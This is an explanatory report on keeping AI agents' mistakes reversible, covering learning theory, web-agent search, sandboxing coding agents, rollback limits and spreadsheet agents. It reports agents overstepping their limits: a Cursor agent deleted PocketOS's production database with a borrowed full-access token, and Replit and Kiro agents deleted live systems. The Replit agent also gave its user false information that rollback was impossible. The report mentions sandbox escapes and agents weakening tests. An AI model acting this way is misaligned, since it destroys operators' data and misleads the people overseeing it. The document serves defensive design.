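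The agent can do better under two conditions. The mentor has to follow a rule from a known family that is simple enough to learn from examples. (Formally, the family needs finite Littlestone dimension, or finite VC dimension with inputs that aren't too concentrated. Both dimensions measure how complicated the rules can be.) Answers also have to carry over to similar cases, a condition called local generalization. If x is the current case and x′ an earlier one, then:

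|safety of the mentor's action for x − safety of using the answer for x′ in x| ≤ C × distance between x and x′

Here C is a constant that the agent doesn't need to know. In the paper's example, if a doctor says it is safe to ignore a 3 mm spot on an X-ray, it is probably safe to ignore a 3.1 mm spot with the same density and location.

The algorithm keeps a weighted list of candidate rules and occasionally, at random, asks the mentor a question to update the weights. At each step it picks a rule and searches past answers for a similar case in which the mentor chose the action that rule recommends. If it finds one, it takes the action. Otherwise, it asks the mentor and follows the answer. The random questions keep the number of mistakes small, and the similarity check limits how much damage each mistake can do. As runs get longer, the total added risk of catastrophe compared with the mentor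 and the rate of questions both approach zero.

The 2025 paper covers only avoiding catastrophe, which an agent might manage while accomplishing little. The 2026 paper extends the result to agents that must also collect reward in a world with irreversible changes. It compares the agent with a mentor who starts from the same place but chooses their own actions, so an agent that lands in Hell falls further behind at every later step. Under the same two conditions, the average regret and the rate of questions still approach zero.

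An agent's question rate may fall very slowly. Plaut and colleagues prove an upper limit on the number of questions that grows as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where T is the number of steps and n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. If an agent asked as often as this limit allows, halving its question rate would take 16 times as many steps with one dimension and about 4 million times as many with ten. They say the algorithm is not ready for practical use and suggest that starting from existing data could improve the limits considerably.

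### Whether the conditions hold for deployed agents

For code, a mentor who knows the answer is often available, because a reviewer can read the change and run the tests before deciding. A manager who approves a price may know the margin but not how customers or competitors will react, in which case asking the manager replaces the agent's guess with a person's. Plaut and colleagues allow for an imperfect mentor, but they guarantee only that the agent will perform close to the mentor's level. In 2025 they argued that high-stakes uses need a mentor who is almost always safe, and that if no such person exists, "perhaps that application should be avoided altogether".

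The mentor in the model also demonstrates the right action, whereas a person using an approval screen usually just accepts or rejects the agent's proposal. The agent learns much less from a rejection than from a demonstration. The mentor also follows a fixed rule, but a manager who approves deep discounts in November may refuse them in January, so the agent would have to treat the date as part of the situation.

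Whether answers carry over from one situation to another depends on how the agent measures similarity. As text, a change from 48.00 to 45.00 looks much like one from 48.00 to 4.50, so an agent that compared the wording of requests might treat approval of one as approval of the other. A better measure would compare the percentage change, the stock on hand and the number of customers who can see the price. The algorithm needs a dependable way to recognise unfamiliar situations, though it doesn't need a way to describe situations in full. Plaut and colleagues compare this to a perfect detector of unusual inputs, which nobody has yet built.

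Language-model agents don't reliably ask when they should. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) tested agents on requests that could match more than one item, including requests to cancel something irreversibly. In one set-up with the open-weight model Qwen3.5-27B, the agent's final message mentioned the other match in 63% of the runs where it acted, after the cancellation had already gone through. Some other agents asked questions when the request was already clear. Because the model may not stop by itself, an operator who wants questions before irreversible actions should have the harness stop those tool calls.

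### Searching by backtracking on the web

Some methods for web agents depend on undoing actions, but undo can become unavailable partway through a job. *Tree Search for Language Model Agents* (Koh, McAleer and colleagues, 2024) describes a way for agents to explore several paths through a website before settling on one. From a given page, the model generates up to five possible next actions, and the agent tries them. A model then classifies each resulting page 20 times as a success, a failure or on the way to success, and the search averages these classifications into a score. The search continues from the page with the highest score, even if that means leaving the current path.

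The agent returns to an earlier page by resetting the whole site and repeating the actions that led there, because the browser's back button can lose typed text or the agent's position on the page. Koh and colleagues tested this on rebuilt copies of shopping, forum and classified-ad sites. With GPT-4o, a 2024 model, search raised the success rate from 18.9% to 26.4% on one set of 910 tasks. On a subset of 200 tasks, success rose with more exploration, from 24.5% without search to 32% with a budget of five page expansions and 37% with 20.

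If one of the agent's search paths goes through checkout, the agent places an order. Resetting a replica shop deletes that order, so the agent can keep searching. On a live site, the agent can't reset the shop after the order reaches the seller. If it replays a path that includes the checkout, it may buy the item again. Koh and colleagues name placing an order as an action that is hard to undo, and propose blocking such actions during search. They expect search to be easier in programming and in Excel, where the agent can undo or reset its actions. A coding agent can also run several attempts at once in disposable copies of its environment.

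*WebOperator* (Dihan, Hashem and colleagues, 2025) describes a search designed for cases where the agent may be unable to return to an earlier page. It explores safe actions early and puts off those that seem likely to change something on the server. Before a click, it judges this from simple cues, such as whether the element is a button and whether the label suggests only navigation. Afterwards, it checks the network traffic for requests of a type that usually changes data. If it finds one, it discards every earlier page as a place to return to and starts a new search from the current one.

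This keeps the search consistent but doesn't undo the buyer's order. The traffic check also comes too late to prevent anything, so prevention depends on the cues before the click. Only about 37% of the actions those cues flagged changed lasting data. If a person had to approve every flagged action, nearly two-thirds of the approval requests would be unnecessary.

Backtracking also has risks unrelated to purchases. On 155 tasks, adding plain tree search to an agent that already considered several actions lowered its success rate from 54.8% to 51.6%, a difference of five tasks. The full system recovered to 60%, mostly through better rules for choosing the next action, including when to risk a destructive one. Before replaying a path, it also checks in a separate browser tab that the pages still match what it saw earlier. Dihan and colleagues acknowledge that this check may always fail on sites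 that change constantly, which leaves the agent with a single path forward.

### Predicting an outcome instead of trying it

An agent can also simulate actions before taking one. In *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?*, Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had a language model describe what each candidate action would probably change on the page. A model scored the descriptions, and the agent carried out only the best action. On rebuilt sites, this raised the success rate from 17.6% to 23.6%, close to tree search's 26.2%. On shopping tasks, it averaged about three minutes, compared with 13 for tree search.

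The method also worked on live sites, where the researchers couldn't run tree search because they couldn't reset the sites. Success rose from 26% to 37% on one set of 100 tasks and from 20.2% to 25% on another set of 104, a gain of only about five tasks on the second set. These figures measure completed tasks, not how many irreversible mistakes the simulation prevented.

The predictions became less useful when Gu and colleagues simulated two or three steps ahead instead of one. The model began to generate actions that the predicted page wouldn't have offered. Every path then looked plausible, and the scores no longer separated good paths from bad. This is a serious limit for purchases, where the harm may appear several steps after the click.

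Later results are mixed. *WebWorld* (2026) trained a simulator on web interactions and used it to look ahead in a set of small web tasks. It reports gains of only 0.5% to 1.2% and concludes that simulators are more valuable for producing training data. *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the quality of the simulator was the problem by giving agents an exact copy of the environment to experiment in, across games and robot tasks. Most models still did worse on average with the copy than without it, though the GPT-5 family was an exception. Some models almost never used the copy, and others misread what it showed them. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may handle this better, but an accurate simulator evidently isn't enough if the agent decides when to consult it.

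The harness can make the check compulsory. *SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a separate model predicts the immediate and later consequences of each proposed action and compares them with a written safety policy. If the predicted risk is too high, the agent has to propose another action. In one example, an agent upgrades a computer's main copy of Python to get a project running. A check of the current screen alone would probably allow the upgrade, which fixes the immediate problem but can break other software that relies on the old version. Repairing that may mean reinstalling the system.

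Chen and colleagues report safety rates above 97.6% on two benchmarks. Much of that testing involved hostile instructions planted in web pages, so the figure doesn't show how often the system would catch an accidental pricing mistake. Other researchers are building similar predictors for particular kinds of software. *SeerGuard* (2026) covers phone apps, and *Computer-Using World Model* (2026) predicts the next screen in Word, Excel and PowerPoint.

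In the cost formula, a successful prediction lowers p, because the agent drops the wrong action before taking it. A predictor that caught half the bad price changes would cut the invented $42.40 to $21.20, plus the cost of false alarms and of running the predictor. It wouldn't help anyone notice or undo the errors that got through. After a price change, the next page is easy to predict because it will show the new price. The loss is harder to predict because it depends on how many people buy before someone corrects the price, and the shop would need some simulation of its customers to estimate that.

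## Giving a coding agent a copy it can break

A coding agent rarely has to predict what a change will do, because it can make the change in a copy of the project and look at the result. Suppose a company asks an agent to move its web shop to a newer payment library. The agent may break the checkout a dozen times before it succeeds, but the failures do no harm if they happen in a copy that no customer uses.

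Operators build such a copy in layers. Some layers hold effects in and others make them easier to find or undo.

| Layer | What it holds in | What it lets someone undo | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Branch or separate working copy | Edits to project files | All the edits, by deleting the copy | Installing the project's packages again |
| Container or small virtual machine | Installed packages, running programs, damage to the system | Everything on the machine, by discarding it | Set-up, start-up time and computing |
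| Limits on files and network | Writes elsewhere, connections to other systems | Nothing | Blocked downloads, exceptions to maintain |
| No production credentials | Changes to live systems | Nothing | Test accounts and stand-in services |
| Snapshots between steps | Nothing | The steps since the last snapshot | Storage and a short pause |
| Tests | Nothing | Nothing, but they show when to go back | Writing and running them |
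| List of changes | Nothing | Single edits, which a reviewer can reject | Reading time |
| Review | Errors the reviewer notices | Anything not yet merged | A skilled person's attention |
| Merge | Nothing | The merged edits, through a further commit | Conflicts with other people's work |

### The files and the machine

Claude Code can give each session a worktree, a separate folder with its own branch that shares the project's Git history. If the payment upgrade fails, the developer deletes the folder and the branch, and the main copy stays as it was. A new worktree contains only the files that Git tracks, so someone has to reinstall the project's packages. It also lacks the settings files that developers keep out of Git, which often hold passwords. Claude Code can copy these in automatically if the developer lists them, but this may give the agent access to real passwords.

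The separation between worktrees has gaps. Claude Code blocks its editing tools from changing the main copy and stops Git commands that point there. But according to Anthropic, these checks don't track which files a shell command writes, so a copy command could still overwrite the developer's main files. Also, if the developer approves a shell command in one worktree and chooses not to be asked again, the approval normally applies to the main copy and every other worktree, and it remains after the worktree is deleted.

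A Git branch covers files, but the payment upgrade will also install packages, start a server and fill a test database. A container gives these their own file system and processes but shares the host operating system's kernel. A virtual machine also has its own kernel, and Anthropic describes a dedicated virtual machine as the strongest separation. The operator can discard either environment with everything in it, including files that Git never recorded.

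Claude Code also has a lighter sandbox, off by default, that uses the operating system to restrict shell commands. It doesn't cover the editing tools, locally connected MCP servers or hooks (scripts that run automatically at set points). If the sandbox can't start, Claude Code runs the commands without it unless a setting prevents this. Anthropic says this sandbox isn't enough for fully unattended work and advises running all of Claude Code in a container, a virtual machine or a wrapper that restricts every part of it.

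Separate machines used to be slow to start, which discouraged people from using a fresh one for each attempt. *Don't Build Agents, Build Environments* (Husain, 2026) describes how the company Ramp avoids this delay. Ramp rebuilds a machine image every 30 minutes with everything installed. An agent then takes a ready machine, fetches the latest code and starts work in under a second. Husain was summarising a talk by an employee of Modal, which sells this kind of infrastructure, so a company building its own should probably expect a slower start.

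Even a separate machine protects other systems only if the agent can't get out of it, and Anthropic and OpenAI both disclosed in 2026 that agents had escaped from test environments.

### Files, network and credentials

OpenAI's Codex recommends giving the agent more access when its edits can be undone. When Codex starts in a folder under version control, it recommends letting the agent edit files there, and otherwise it recommends read-only access. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* also lists the default limits for commands on a developer's own computer, which can write only to the current workspace and have no network access.

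By default, Codex makes the project's `.git` folder, which holds the version history, read-only within that workspace. A sandboxed command therefore can't destroy the history, but it can't add a commit either. Claude Code's sandbox, by default, protects only the parts of the folder that could make Git run other programs. Commands can write to the rest so that the agent can commit its own work, but this leaves old versions less protected than in Codex.

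Reading is harder to limit than writing. By default, a sandboxed command in Claude Code can read almost the whole computer, including files that contain credentials. The product has no built-in list of secrets to hide, so the developer has to name each file. OpenAI offers a similar setting that blocks reads of chosen paths while leaving the workspace writable.

The network limits are usually a list of permitted addresses. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes the company's internal policy, which allows expected destinations, blocks unwanted ones and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. Such a list controls where data can go but not what a command sends there. Claude Code's network filter checks the destination's name and by default doesn't inspect encrypted traffic. If the payment upgrade needs access to a code-hosting site to download a library, a command may also be able to upload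 data there.

Credentials are important, and the cloud versions of Codex and Claude Code both limit which ones the agent gets. During set-up, Codex's cloud machine can use the network and any secrets the developer has supplied, for instance to download private packages. Codex removes the secrets before the agent starts, and the agent works offline unless the developer allows network access. In Claude Code's cloud sessions, the developer's main GitHub token stays outside the sandbox, and the agent gets narrower credentials for the repository.

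Claude Code can also replace a credential with a meaningless placeholder. When a command sends a request to an approved address, a proxy outside the sandbox swaps in the real value. According to Anthropic, the real credential therefore never appears in the command or its logs. The agent can't leak the credential because it never has it, but it can still use it for anything the approved service allows, including deleting a database if the credential permits that.

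The operator therefore has to restrict what the key can do as well as hide it. For the payment upgrade, the company could supply a test key from its payment provider, which would let the agent complete purchases without moving money. Somebody must maintain the test account, though, and it may behave differently from the real one, so the tests will miss any fault that appears only with live bank cards.

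### Saving, testing and merging

An agent that works for an hour needs intermediate points it can return to. Before each user prompt, Claude Code saves the state of the files it edits, but a single prompt can lead to hundreds of tool calls. If the agent goes wrong after the two-hundredth call, this feature can only restore the files to their state before the first. OpenAI recommends frequent commits so that a developer can roll back in small steps.

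Claude Code keeps saved copies for only the 100 most recent checkpoints in a session and deletes them about 30 days after the last save. The copies usually miss edits by subagents, the helper agents that a main agent starts for parts of a job, and a restore skips files that are links to other places. Anthropic tells users to keep using version control as well. A snapshot of the whole machine also covers installed packages and test data, but takes more storage.

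The agent uses tests to decide which saved state to keep. In the payment upgrade, they might check that a purchase charges the card once and that an expired card fails. If nobody wrote a test for refunds, the tests can all pass even when refunds are broken. An agent that can edit the tests can also weaken them until they pass, so it makes sense to keep a second copy that the agent can't edit and run it on the finished work.

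The developer can then check the diff, which lists every line the agent added or removed. Osmani advises treating an agent's output like a contribution from an untrusted stranger and merging it only after verification. The diff makes this possible, but it leaves out files that Git ignores and anything the agent's commands did elsewhere. To find out whether the agent contacted an outside service, a reviewer needs a log of its tool calls, which Codex can export if the developer turns this on.

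The reviewer also has to look for files that take effect later. Anthropic warns that an agent able to write certain configuration files could leave behind a hook or a permission rule that takes effect outside the sandbox the next time someone starts the program. Its tools block writes to many of these files. On Linux, however, the wrapper that confines the whole program builds part of its list of blocked files at startup, so it doesn't cover project folders that the agent creates afterwards. Anthropic recommends checking those folders after unattended runs.

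Ordinary program code raises the same concern once it is merged. The agent never held the live payment key, but its code will run with that key in production. A mistake in the code can then charge real customers. Sandboxing the agent doesn't limit what its code does after release, and review is the last safeguard before then.

Until the merge, the company can reject all of the agent's edits with no further work. Afterwards, it can add a commit that reverses them. This leaves colleagues' later commits in place, unlike the branch reset in Waghmare and Sufi's tests, which removed one. Reversing the edits is harder if colleagues have built on them, because it may break their work. If a merge automatically starts a release, it also has an external effect.

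### Many attempts, one merge

Copies also let several agents try the same job at once. The company could start five agents on the payment upgrade, each in its own worktree or machine, then keep the best result and delete the other four. Anthropic recommends worktrees to keep parallel sessions from editing the same files. The agents still need separate test databases, or one attempt may fail because another has changed the data.

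If each attempt succeeds with probability s, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is:

1 − (1 − s)^k

If s = 0.5, one attempt works half the time, and at least one of five works about 97% of the time. At $2 of computing per attempt, the company pays $10 for all five (these figures are invented). The four attempts it discards cost $8 in total, however badly they went, provided their effects stayed in their copies. In a live shop, all five attempts would reach customers, including the four the company meant to discard.

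The calculation is optimistic in two ways. Copies of the same model, given the same instructions, tend to make the same mistakes, so the attempts aren't independent. Someone also has to recognise the successful one. Suppose the tests pass every correct attempt and also pass a wrong one with probability f. If the company picks at random among the attempts that pass, the chance that its choice is correct is:

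s ÷ (s + (1 − s) × f)

With s = 0.5 and f = 0.1, the choice is correct about 91% of the time. On a harder job, with s = 0.1 and the same tests, it is correct only 53% of the time. Running 20 attempts at the harder job gives a 98.5% chance that at least one will pass, but the choice is still wrong nearly half the time. Past a certain point, the company gains more from better tests than from more attempts.

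### What a rollback cannot call back

Everything so far depends on effects staying inside the copy. Engineers who build distributed systems, in which several computers cooperate by exchanging messages, have studied what happens when effects escape, which they call the output commit problem. Elnozahy, Alvisi, Wang and Johnson describe it in their 2002 survey of rollback-recovery protocols. When one computer crashes, the system can return to a saved state and continue, even if that means rolling back other computers that received messages from the failed one. But it can't roll back the outside world. Their examples are a printer, which can't take back a character it has printed, and a cash machine, which can't recover the money it has paid out.

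The standard solution is to delay each output until the system has saved enough information to guarantee that no later crash will force it back to a point before that output. A cash machine, for example, pays out only after the bank's record of the withdrawal is safe. The drawback is a short wait before every output.

This solution ensures that a system keeps a record of everything it has sent. But an agent's mistake is usually in the message itself. If the agent deletes the wrong database, a perfect record of the request doesn't help much. The delay is more useful, because while the output waits, a test or a person can check it and the agent can still roll everything back.

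If an agent commits a file containing a password, it can delete the commit without exposing the password as long as the commit exists only in the sandbox. Pushing sends the commit to a shared server, where other people can copy it. GitHub's guidance on removing sensitive data is to revoke the exposed credential first, because rewriting the history doesn't remove it from copies people have already made. Revoking the password works well if nobody has used it yet, but it can't recover data that someone has already copied. Scanning for secrets just before the push takes a few seconds and can catch the password before it leaves the sandbox.

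Programmers publish reusable code on public registries such as npm, and other people's software may download it automatically. npm lets an owner withdraw a new package within 72 hours if no other package on the registry depends on it, and sets stricter conditions after that. Withdrawal doesn't remove the package from computers that have installed it, and the owner can never reuse the version number. The usual remedy is to publish a corrected version and hope that people upgrade.

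Rolling back a website deployment may take a minute, but it doesn't undo the effects of requests the site has already handled. Rolling back can also make things worse. In late July 2012, the American broker Knight Capital installed new trading software on seven of its eight servers. The eighth still contained old code, which began sending unintended orders when the new software went into use on 1 August. According to the Securities and Exchange Commission's 2013 order, Knight's staff responded by removing the new software from the seven servers where it was working correctly, which activated the old code there too. The company lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. No AI agent was involved, but an agent told to "roll back the last release" could make the same mistake.

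An operator can often restore a production database to any recent moment if they have kept a backup and a continuous log of changes. If an agent makes a mistake at 2:01, restoring the database to 2:00 removes the mistake, but it also removes every customer order placed since 2:00 unless someone re-enters them by hand. Restoring the database also does not undo confirmation emails or card payments that the shop has already sent through other companies.

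These examples are hard to reconcile with the claim that snapshots make everything recoverable. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab makes a version of this claim for the hosting company Railway, whose philosophy is that users can undo every action. That is a realistic goal for resources Railway controls, such as storage, because it can hold deleted data for two days and restore it. But no hosting company can undo a payment that a bank has processed or take back a web page that customers have read.

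Even within the sandbox, the claim holds only if the agent can't delete both the original and the snapshot. In April 2026, what happened to a small software company depended on that condition.

### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. On Friday 24 April, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's production database. Crane, PocketOS's founder, described the deletion in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, posted the next day, when nobody knew whether the data could be recovered.

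The agent was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a test version of the system that customers don't use. A credential didn't match, and the agent decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, which hosted the company's data. Nobody had asked it to delete anything. It searched for an access token to make the deletion and found one in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web addresses, but it also allowed every other operation on the account.

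The agent then sent Railway one request, and Railway's system immediately deleted the production volume without asking for confirmation. The whole incident took nine seconds. The agent later wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. Aquino (2026), in *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business*, adds that the volume had the same name in both environments.

Deleting the volume also deleted PocketOS's backups. Railway's *Backups* describes daily, weekly and monthly schedules, with monthly copies kept for 89 days, but a fuller schedule wouldn't have helped, because those backups would have been deleted too. The newest copy Crane could find elsewhere was three months old. On Saturday morning, customers arrived at rental counters where staff had no record of their bookings. Crane restored the old copy and spent the day helping the rental companies reconstruct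 reservations from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails.

Railway recovered the data on Sunday. Its chief executive, Jake Cooper, told ABC News that his team had restored the backups within 30 minutes of connecting with Crane, and Crane gave the same figure (Leib, 2026, *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*). Railway keeps separate disaster backups at another site in case a data centre fails. Abdelwahab wrote that the customer was running again with all its data, and *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data back* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) describes the recovery as apparently complete.

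The Deep Dive's *An AI Coding Agent Deleted a Startup's Entire Database in 9 Seconds* reports instead that a three-month gap remained. That gap matches the old copy Crane used as a stopgap on Saturday, so the article probably took it from the first post. Full recovery seems more likely, since Railway and its customer both reported that the data was back, although it came too late to prevent Saturday's problems at the rental counters.

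Crane blamed both suppliers. Cursor had advertised protections against destructive commands, and the project's written rules also prohibited them, but the agent acted anyway. Crane concluded that instructions in a prompt are only advice and that the systems carrying out the request must enforce the rules. Much of the post covers the agent's "confession", in which it listed the rules it had broken. A model writes such an explanation afterwards, from the text in its context, so the confession is weak evidence of why the agent acted, though it does confirm that having the rules in its context was not enough to stop it.

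Cooper said a "rogue customer AI" using a token with full permissions had called an old part of Railway's API. Railway accepted part of the responsibility. Abdelwahab said customers who deleted a volume through the website had 48 hours to change their minds, while deletions through the API were immediate. Railway has since added the delay to API deletions and to the deletion of backups.

Crane wrote that every Railway token had unlimited permissions. Railway's Abdelwahab replied that tokens with narrower permissions existed, but admitted that the page for creating tokens hadn't made that option obvious. ABC News asked Cursor and Anthropic for comment, and Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from either company about its role in the deletion.

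Almost any one of several missing safeguards would have changed the outcome. The agent couldn't have touched production without the token, and it couldn't have used the token if a network limit had blocked access to Railway. A 48-hour delay would have made the deletion only an inconvenience. PocketOS had a separate staging environment, but the agent could still read a credential that gave access to both staging and production. A deletion made through one of Railway's interfaces could be restored, while the same deletion made through the other was apparently final, so an operator sorting tool calls by reversibility has to test the interface the agent will actually use.

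### Three other failures

In July 2025, the investor Jason Lemkin was building an app with an agent from Replit, a company that lets people make software by describing it. During a freeze, when Lemkin had told the agent to change nothing, it deleted a live database with records of more than 1,200 executives. The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible, but he tried one and it worked.

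Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and wrote that it should never have been possible. The agent had lacked a database it could safely break. The company began separating development databases from production ones automatically, and started work on a mode in which the agent can plan without changing anything. A snapshot existed, but the agent had given Lemkin false information about it. A recovery drill beforehand would have shown him that the rollback worked.

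The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that Kiro, a coding agent from Amazon's cloud division, AWS, had contributed to a 13-hour interruption at AWS the previous December. Engineers had let the agent fix a problem, and it chose to delete an environment and rebuild it. The interruption affected a service that customers use to track their cloud spending, in one region in mainland China.

Amazon disputed the newspaper's emphasis. It blamed user error, specifically access controls that gave an engineer broader permissions than intended, and said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. That may well be true, but both accounts describe the same gap. The agent worked with the engineer's permissions on a live system, and nobody else had to approve the deletion. Amazon has since required a second person to review access to production. Rebuilding the environment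 eventually restored the service, but customers could not use it for most of a day.

The third case is less certain. In September 2026, a developer wrote on Reddit that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds. TechRadar's *'Do not let programs run commands on your machine'* reports the claim as an allegation and notes that the post has disappeared. A second report, *'I broke something'* (Fadilpašić, 2026), mentions that the agent apologised. One deleted post is weak evidence, and it doesn't show which protections the developer had switched on.

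Such a loss is at least possible. Deleting so many files so quickly suggests a shell command, and as in the earlier survey data example, neither Claude Code's sandbox nor its rewind feature protects project files from shell commands. A disposable copy would have protected the originals, provided that no command could reach them. With frequent commits, and the history stored somewhere the agent couldn't write, the user could have restored every file that Git tracked.

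Programmers have these tools and are in the habit of using them. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* describes a professor who asked Claude to renumber pages and lost a year of lecture notes along with the syllabus. Few people keep lecture notes under version control, so when an agent works on ordinary documents instead of code, there may be no earlier version to restore.

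## Letting an agent edit spreadsheets

A spreadsheet is usually easier to recover than a folder of lecture notes. Excel and Google Sheets can undo edits and keep earlier versions, and anyone can save a copy before an agent starts work.

| Way back | What it restores | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Undo list | One user's recent steps, in reverse order | Some actions empty the list |
| Version history | The whole file as it was at an earlier time | Colleagues lose later edits, and old versions may disappear |
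| Saved copy | The whole file, or any cells that someone copies back | Somebody has to make it beforehand |

### Whether Ctrl+Z works on an agent's edits

Whether a user can undo an agent's edits depends partly on how the agent makes them. According to Microsoft, Excel disables the Undo command after a macro (a small program stored in a workbook) runs, unless the macro supplies its own undo procedure. Undo also doesn't work on changes made by Office Scripts, a newer way to automate Excel. The user has to restore an earlier version of the workbook, which Microsoft makes available only for files in OneDrive or SharePoint, its online storage services.

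Anthropic's and OpenAI's Excel agents are add-ins, extensions that run inside the program. Until 2025, a third-party add-in's changes cleared the undo list, including the user's own earlier steps. Users can now reverse most add-in changes with Ctrl+Z (Wu, 2025, *Excel announces undo support for 3rd-party web add-ins*). By default, each batch of changes is a separate undo step. A developer can group several batches into one step, but a group can stay open for at most two minutes, so a long job may still take many presses to undo.

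Some add-in actions still can't be undone. According to Microsoft, these include deleting or copying a worksheet, saving the workbook and refreshing its data connections. Each of these also clears the undo list, so if an agent changes 200 formulas and then saves the workbook through the add-in interface, the user can't undo any of the changes with Ctrl+Z. The actions that can't be undone also vary by platform. If an add-in renames a worksheet, the user can undo it in Excel on the web, but not on Windows or Mac.

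In Google Sheets, the Gemini assistant shows an Undo button after it performs an action, but only until the user makes further changes. Scripts may be harder to reverse. In *Reverting/undoing a sheet change atomically made via Spreadsheet Service*, IK (2025) asked other developers about undoing a script's edits to several sheets in a single step. It is safer to save a named version before the script runs.

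### Version history and other people's edits

Version history covers steps the undo list misses, but it restores the whole file, so colleagues' later edits disappear too. Help Desk Geek's *How to View Excel Version History and Restore Previous Versions* notes that the replaced version usually stays in the version history for a period that depends on the organisation's settings. It advises asking co-authors to stop editing before a restore.

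Google Sheets may merge old revisions, so the version from just before an agent's edit may be lost. According to Google's *Find what's changed in a file*, naming a version prevents this, but a spreadsheet can have only 15 named versions, and the file's owner can permanently delete the history. Users can also make a separate copy of an earlier version and copy back only the damaged cells, keeping colleagues' later work.

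Google Drive typically keeps old revisions of an uploaded Excel file for 30 days, but it may delete them sooner once there are 100, according to Google's *Manage file revisions*. An agent that uploads a new version after every small change could reach that number in an afternoon. The operator can mark up to 200 revisions to keep permanently.

None of this stops colleagues from using a wrong figure in the meantime. Microsoft's *What is Copilot in Excel?* warns that once the user saves changes made by Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, everyone with access can see them, including people working in the file at the time. With autosave on, this can happen before the user has checked the changes. Microsoft's *Copilot in Excel tips* therefore suggests turning autosave off for experiments.

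### How the agents show their changes

Microsoft's *Get started with Copilot in Excel* describes three modes. Copilot starts in edit mode, where it can change the workbook directly. In plan mode it writes out its approach for the user to confirm before it edits, and in chat mode it changes nothing. According to Microsoft's *What's New in Excel (April 2026)*, Copilot highlights its edits on the grid and puts a green marker on each changed sheet, then removes these marks when the user is done. Chris Menard Training's *Excel Copilot Now Works on Local Files (Edit with Copilot)* shows the last step, where the user reads a list of changes and clicks Done to accept them.

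Since August 2026, Copilot has also been able to help undo specific edits, according to Microsoft's announcements in Releasebot's *Excel Updates & Release Notes* (2026). A test version released in November groups Copilot's edits into summary cards, which should make long jobs easier to review.

For a single action such as sorting or replacing text, Gemini shows a preview card and changes nothing until the user clicks Apply. For larger jobs, the user reviews a plan and an outline and can stop the work partway, according to Google's *Build or edit entire spreadsheets with Gemini in Sheets*.

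Anthropic's Excel add-in warns before overwriting data and asks the user to confirm operations it classes as risky. Anthropic's *Use Claude for Excel* still advises starting from a trusted copy before any wide edit. An older Anthropic guide, *Claude in Excel*, describes how the add-in highlights each cell it updates, adds a comment and can log its actions on a separate sheet.

OpenAI's add-in asks for approval before applying changes, according to Windows Report's *ChatGPT Lands Inside Excel & Google Sheets as an Add-On*. OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Excel and Google Sheets* recommends duplicating the file before important work, asking the agent which sheets and ranges it will modify, and asking afterwards for a list of exactly what changed.

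The agent's own list of changes may leave something out, so it is worth checking against the program's record. Excel's Show Changes pane shows the author, time, location and previous value of each edit for up to 365 days, according to Microsoft's *Show changes made in a workbook*. But Microsoft's *Get help with Show Changes in Excel* warns that previous values may be missing for edits made by macros or add-ins, such as the Anthropic and OpenAI agents. The pane also leaves out changes to formatting, filters, charts and PivotTables (Excel's summary tables).

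Google Sheets can show the edit history of a single cell, but that history may omit changes produced by formulas. If an agent changes one of the inputs to a total, someone who checks the total's history may see no edit.

### Why a wrong total goes unnoticed

The main danger in a spreadsheet is that an error can go unnoticed and do harm, even if it would be easy to undo. Programmers have tests that fail when a change breaks something, but most workbooks have none. Excel shows an error when it can't calculate a formula, but a formula that adds up the wrong cells still returns a number.

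Suppose a department lists its planned costs in rows 2 to 53 of a shared workbook (the figures are invented). The costs come to £1,250,000 against a limit of £1,260,000, so £10,000 is left. The manager asks an agent to group the costs by supplier and rebuild the summary. The agent does so neatly, but it writes the total as `=SUM(B2:B50)`, which misses the last three rows and their £40,000 of costs. The summary now shows a total of £1,210,000, which is 3.2% too low, and £50,000 left to spend.

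The list of changes includes the new formula, but the manager would notice the problem only by remembering that the costs run to row 53. At eleven o'clock the manager signs a £36,000 equipment lease that the department can't cancel. On Thursday a bookkeeper compares the workbook with the purchase orders and finds the missing rows.

Correcting the formula takes a minute, and the original workbook has been in the version history all week. But with the lease, the department's costs come to £1,286,000, which is £26,000 over the limit. Although the error was easy to undo, the manager was unlikely to notice it in time. If the agent had made the total ten times too large, the manager would probably have seen it at once.

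A control total would have caught this error. It is a second calculation that should reach the same answer a different way, such as adding the costs by month instead of by supplier. The monthly figures would still have come to £1,250,000, and the £40,000 difference would have shown that something was missing. The control total should be kept where the agent can't edit it, for the same reason that a coding agent shouldn't be able to rewrite its own tests.

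Careful reading is a weaker check. In a 1999 experiment, the spreadsheet researcher Raymond Panko asked students to look for planted errors in a workbook. Working alone, they found about 63% of the errors, even though that was their only task. A manager who opens a workbook to see how much money is left will probably find fewer.

People made costly spreadsheet errors long before agents did. In 2003, the Canadian power company TransAlta lost $24 million because of a cut-and-paste error in an Excel sheet of bids for electricity transmission contracts in New York. Nobody caught the error before the company submitted the bids, so TransAlta bought more contracts than it wanted, at higher prices. Correcting the spreadsheet afterwards could not recover the money.

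### How often spreadsheet agents get it wrong

The best-known test of spreadsheet agents is SpreadsheetBench, a set of 912 tasks taken from questions on Excel forums. A program compares the agent's finished cells with a correct answer. OpenAI reported a score of 45.5% for ChatGPT agent in July 2025, and Microsoft reported 57.2% for Agent Mode in Excel that September. Google later reported 70.48% for Gemini in Sheets, close to the 71% that the SpreadsheetBench paper reports for people.

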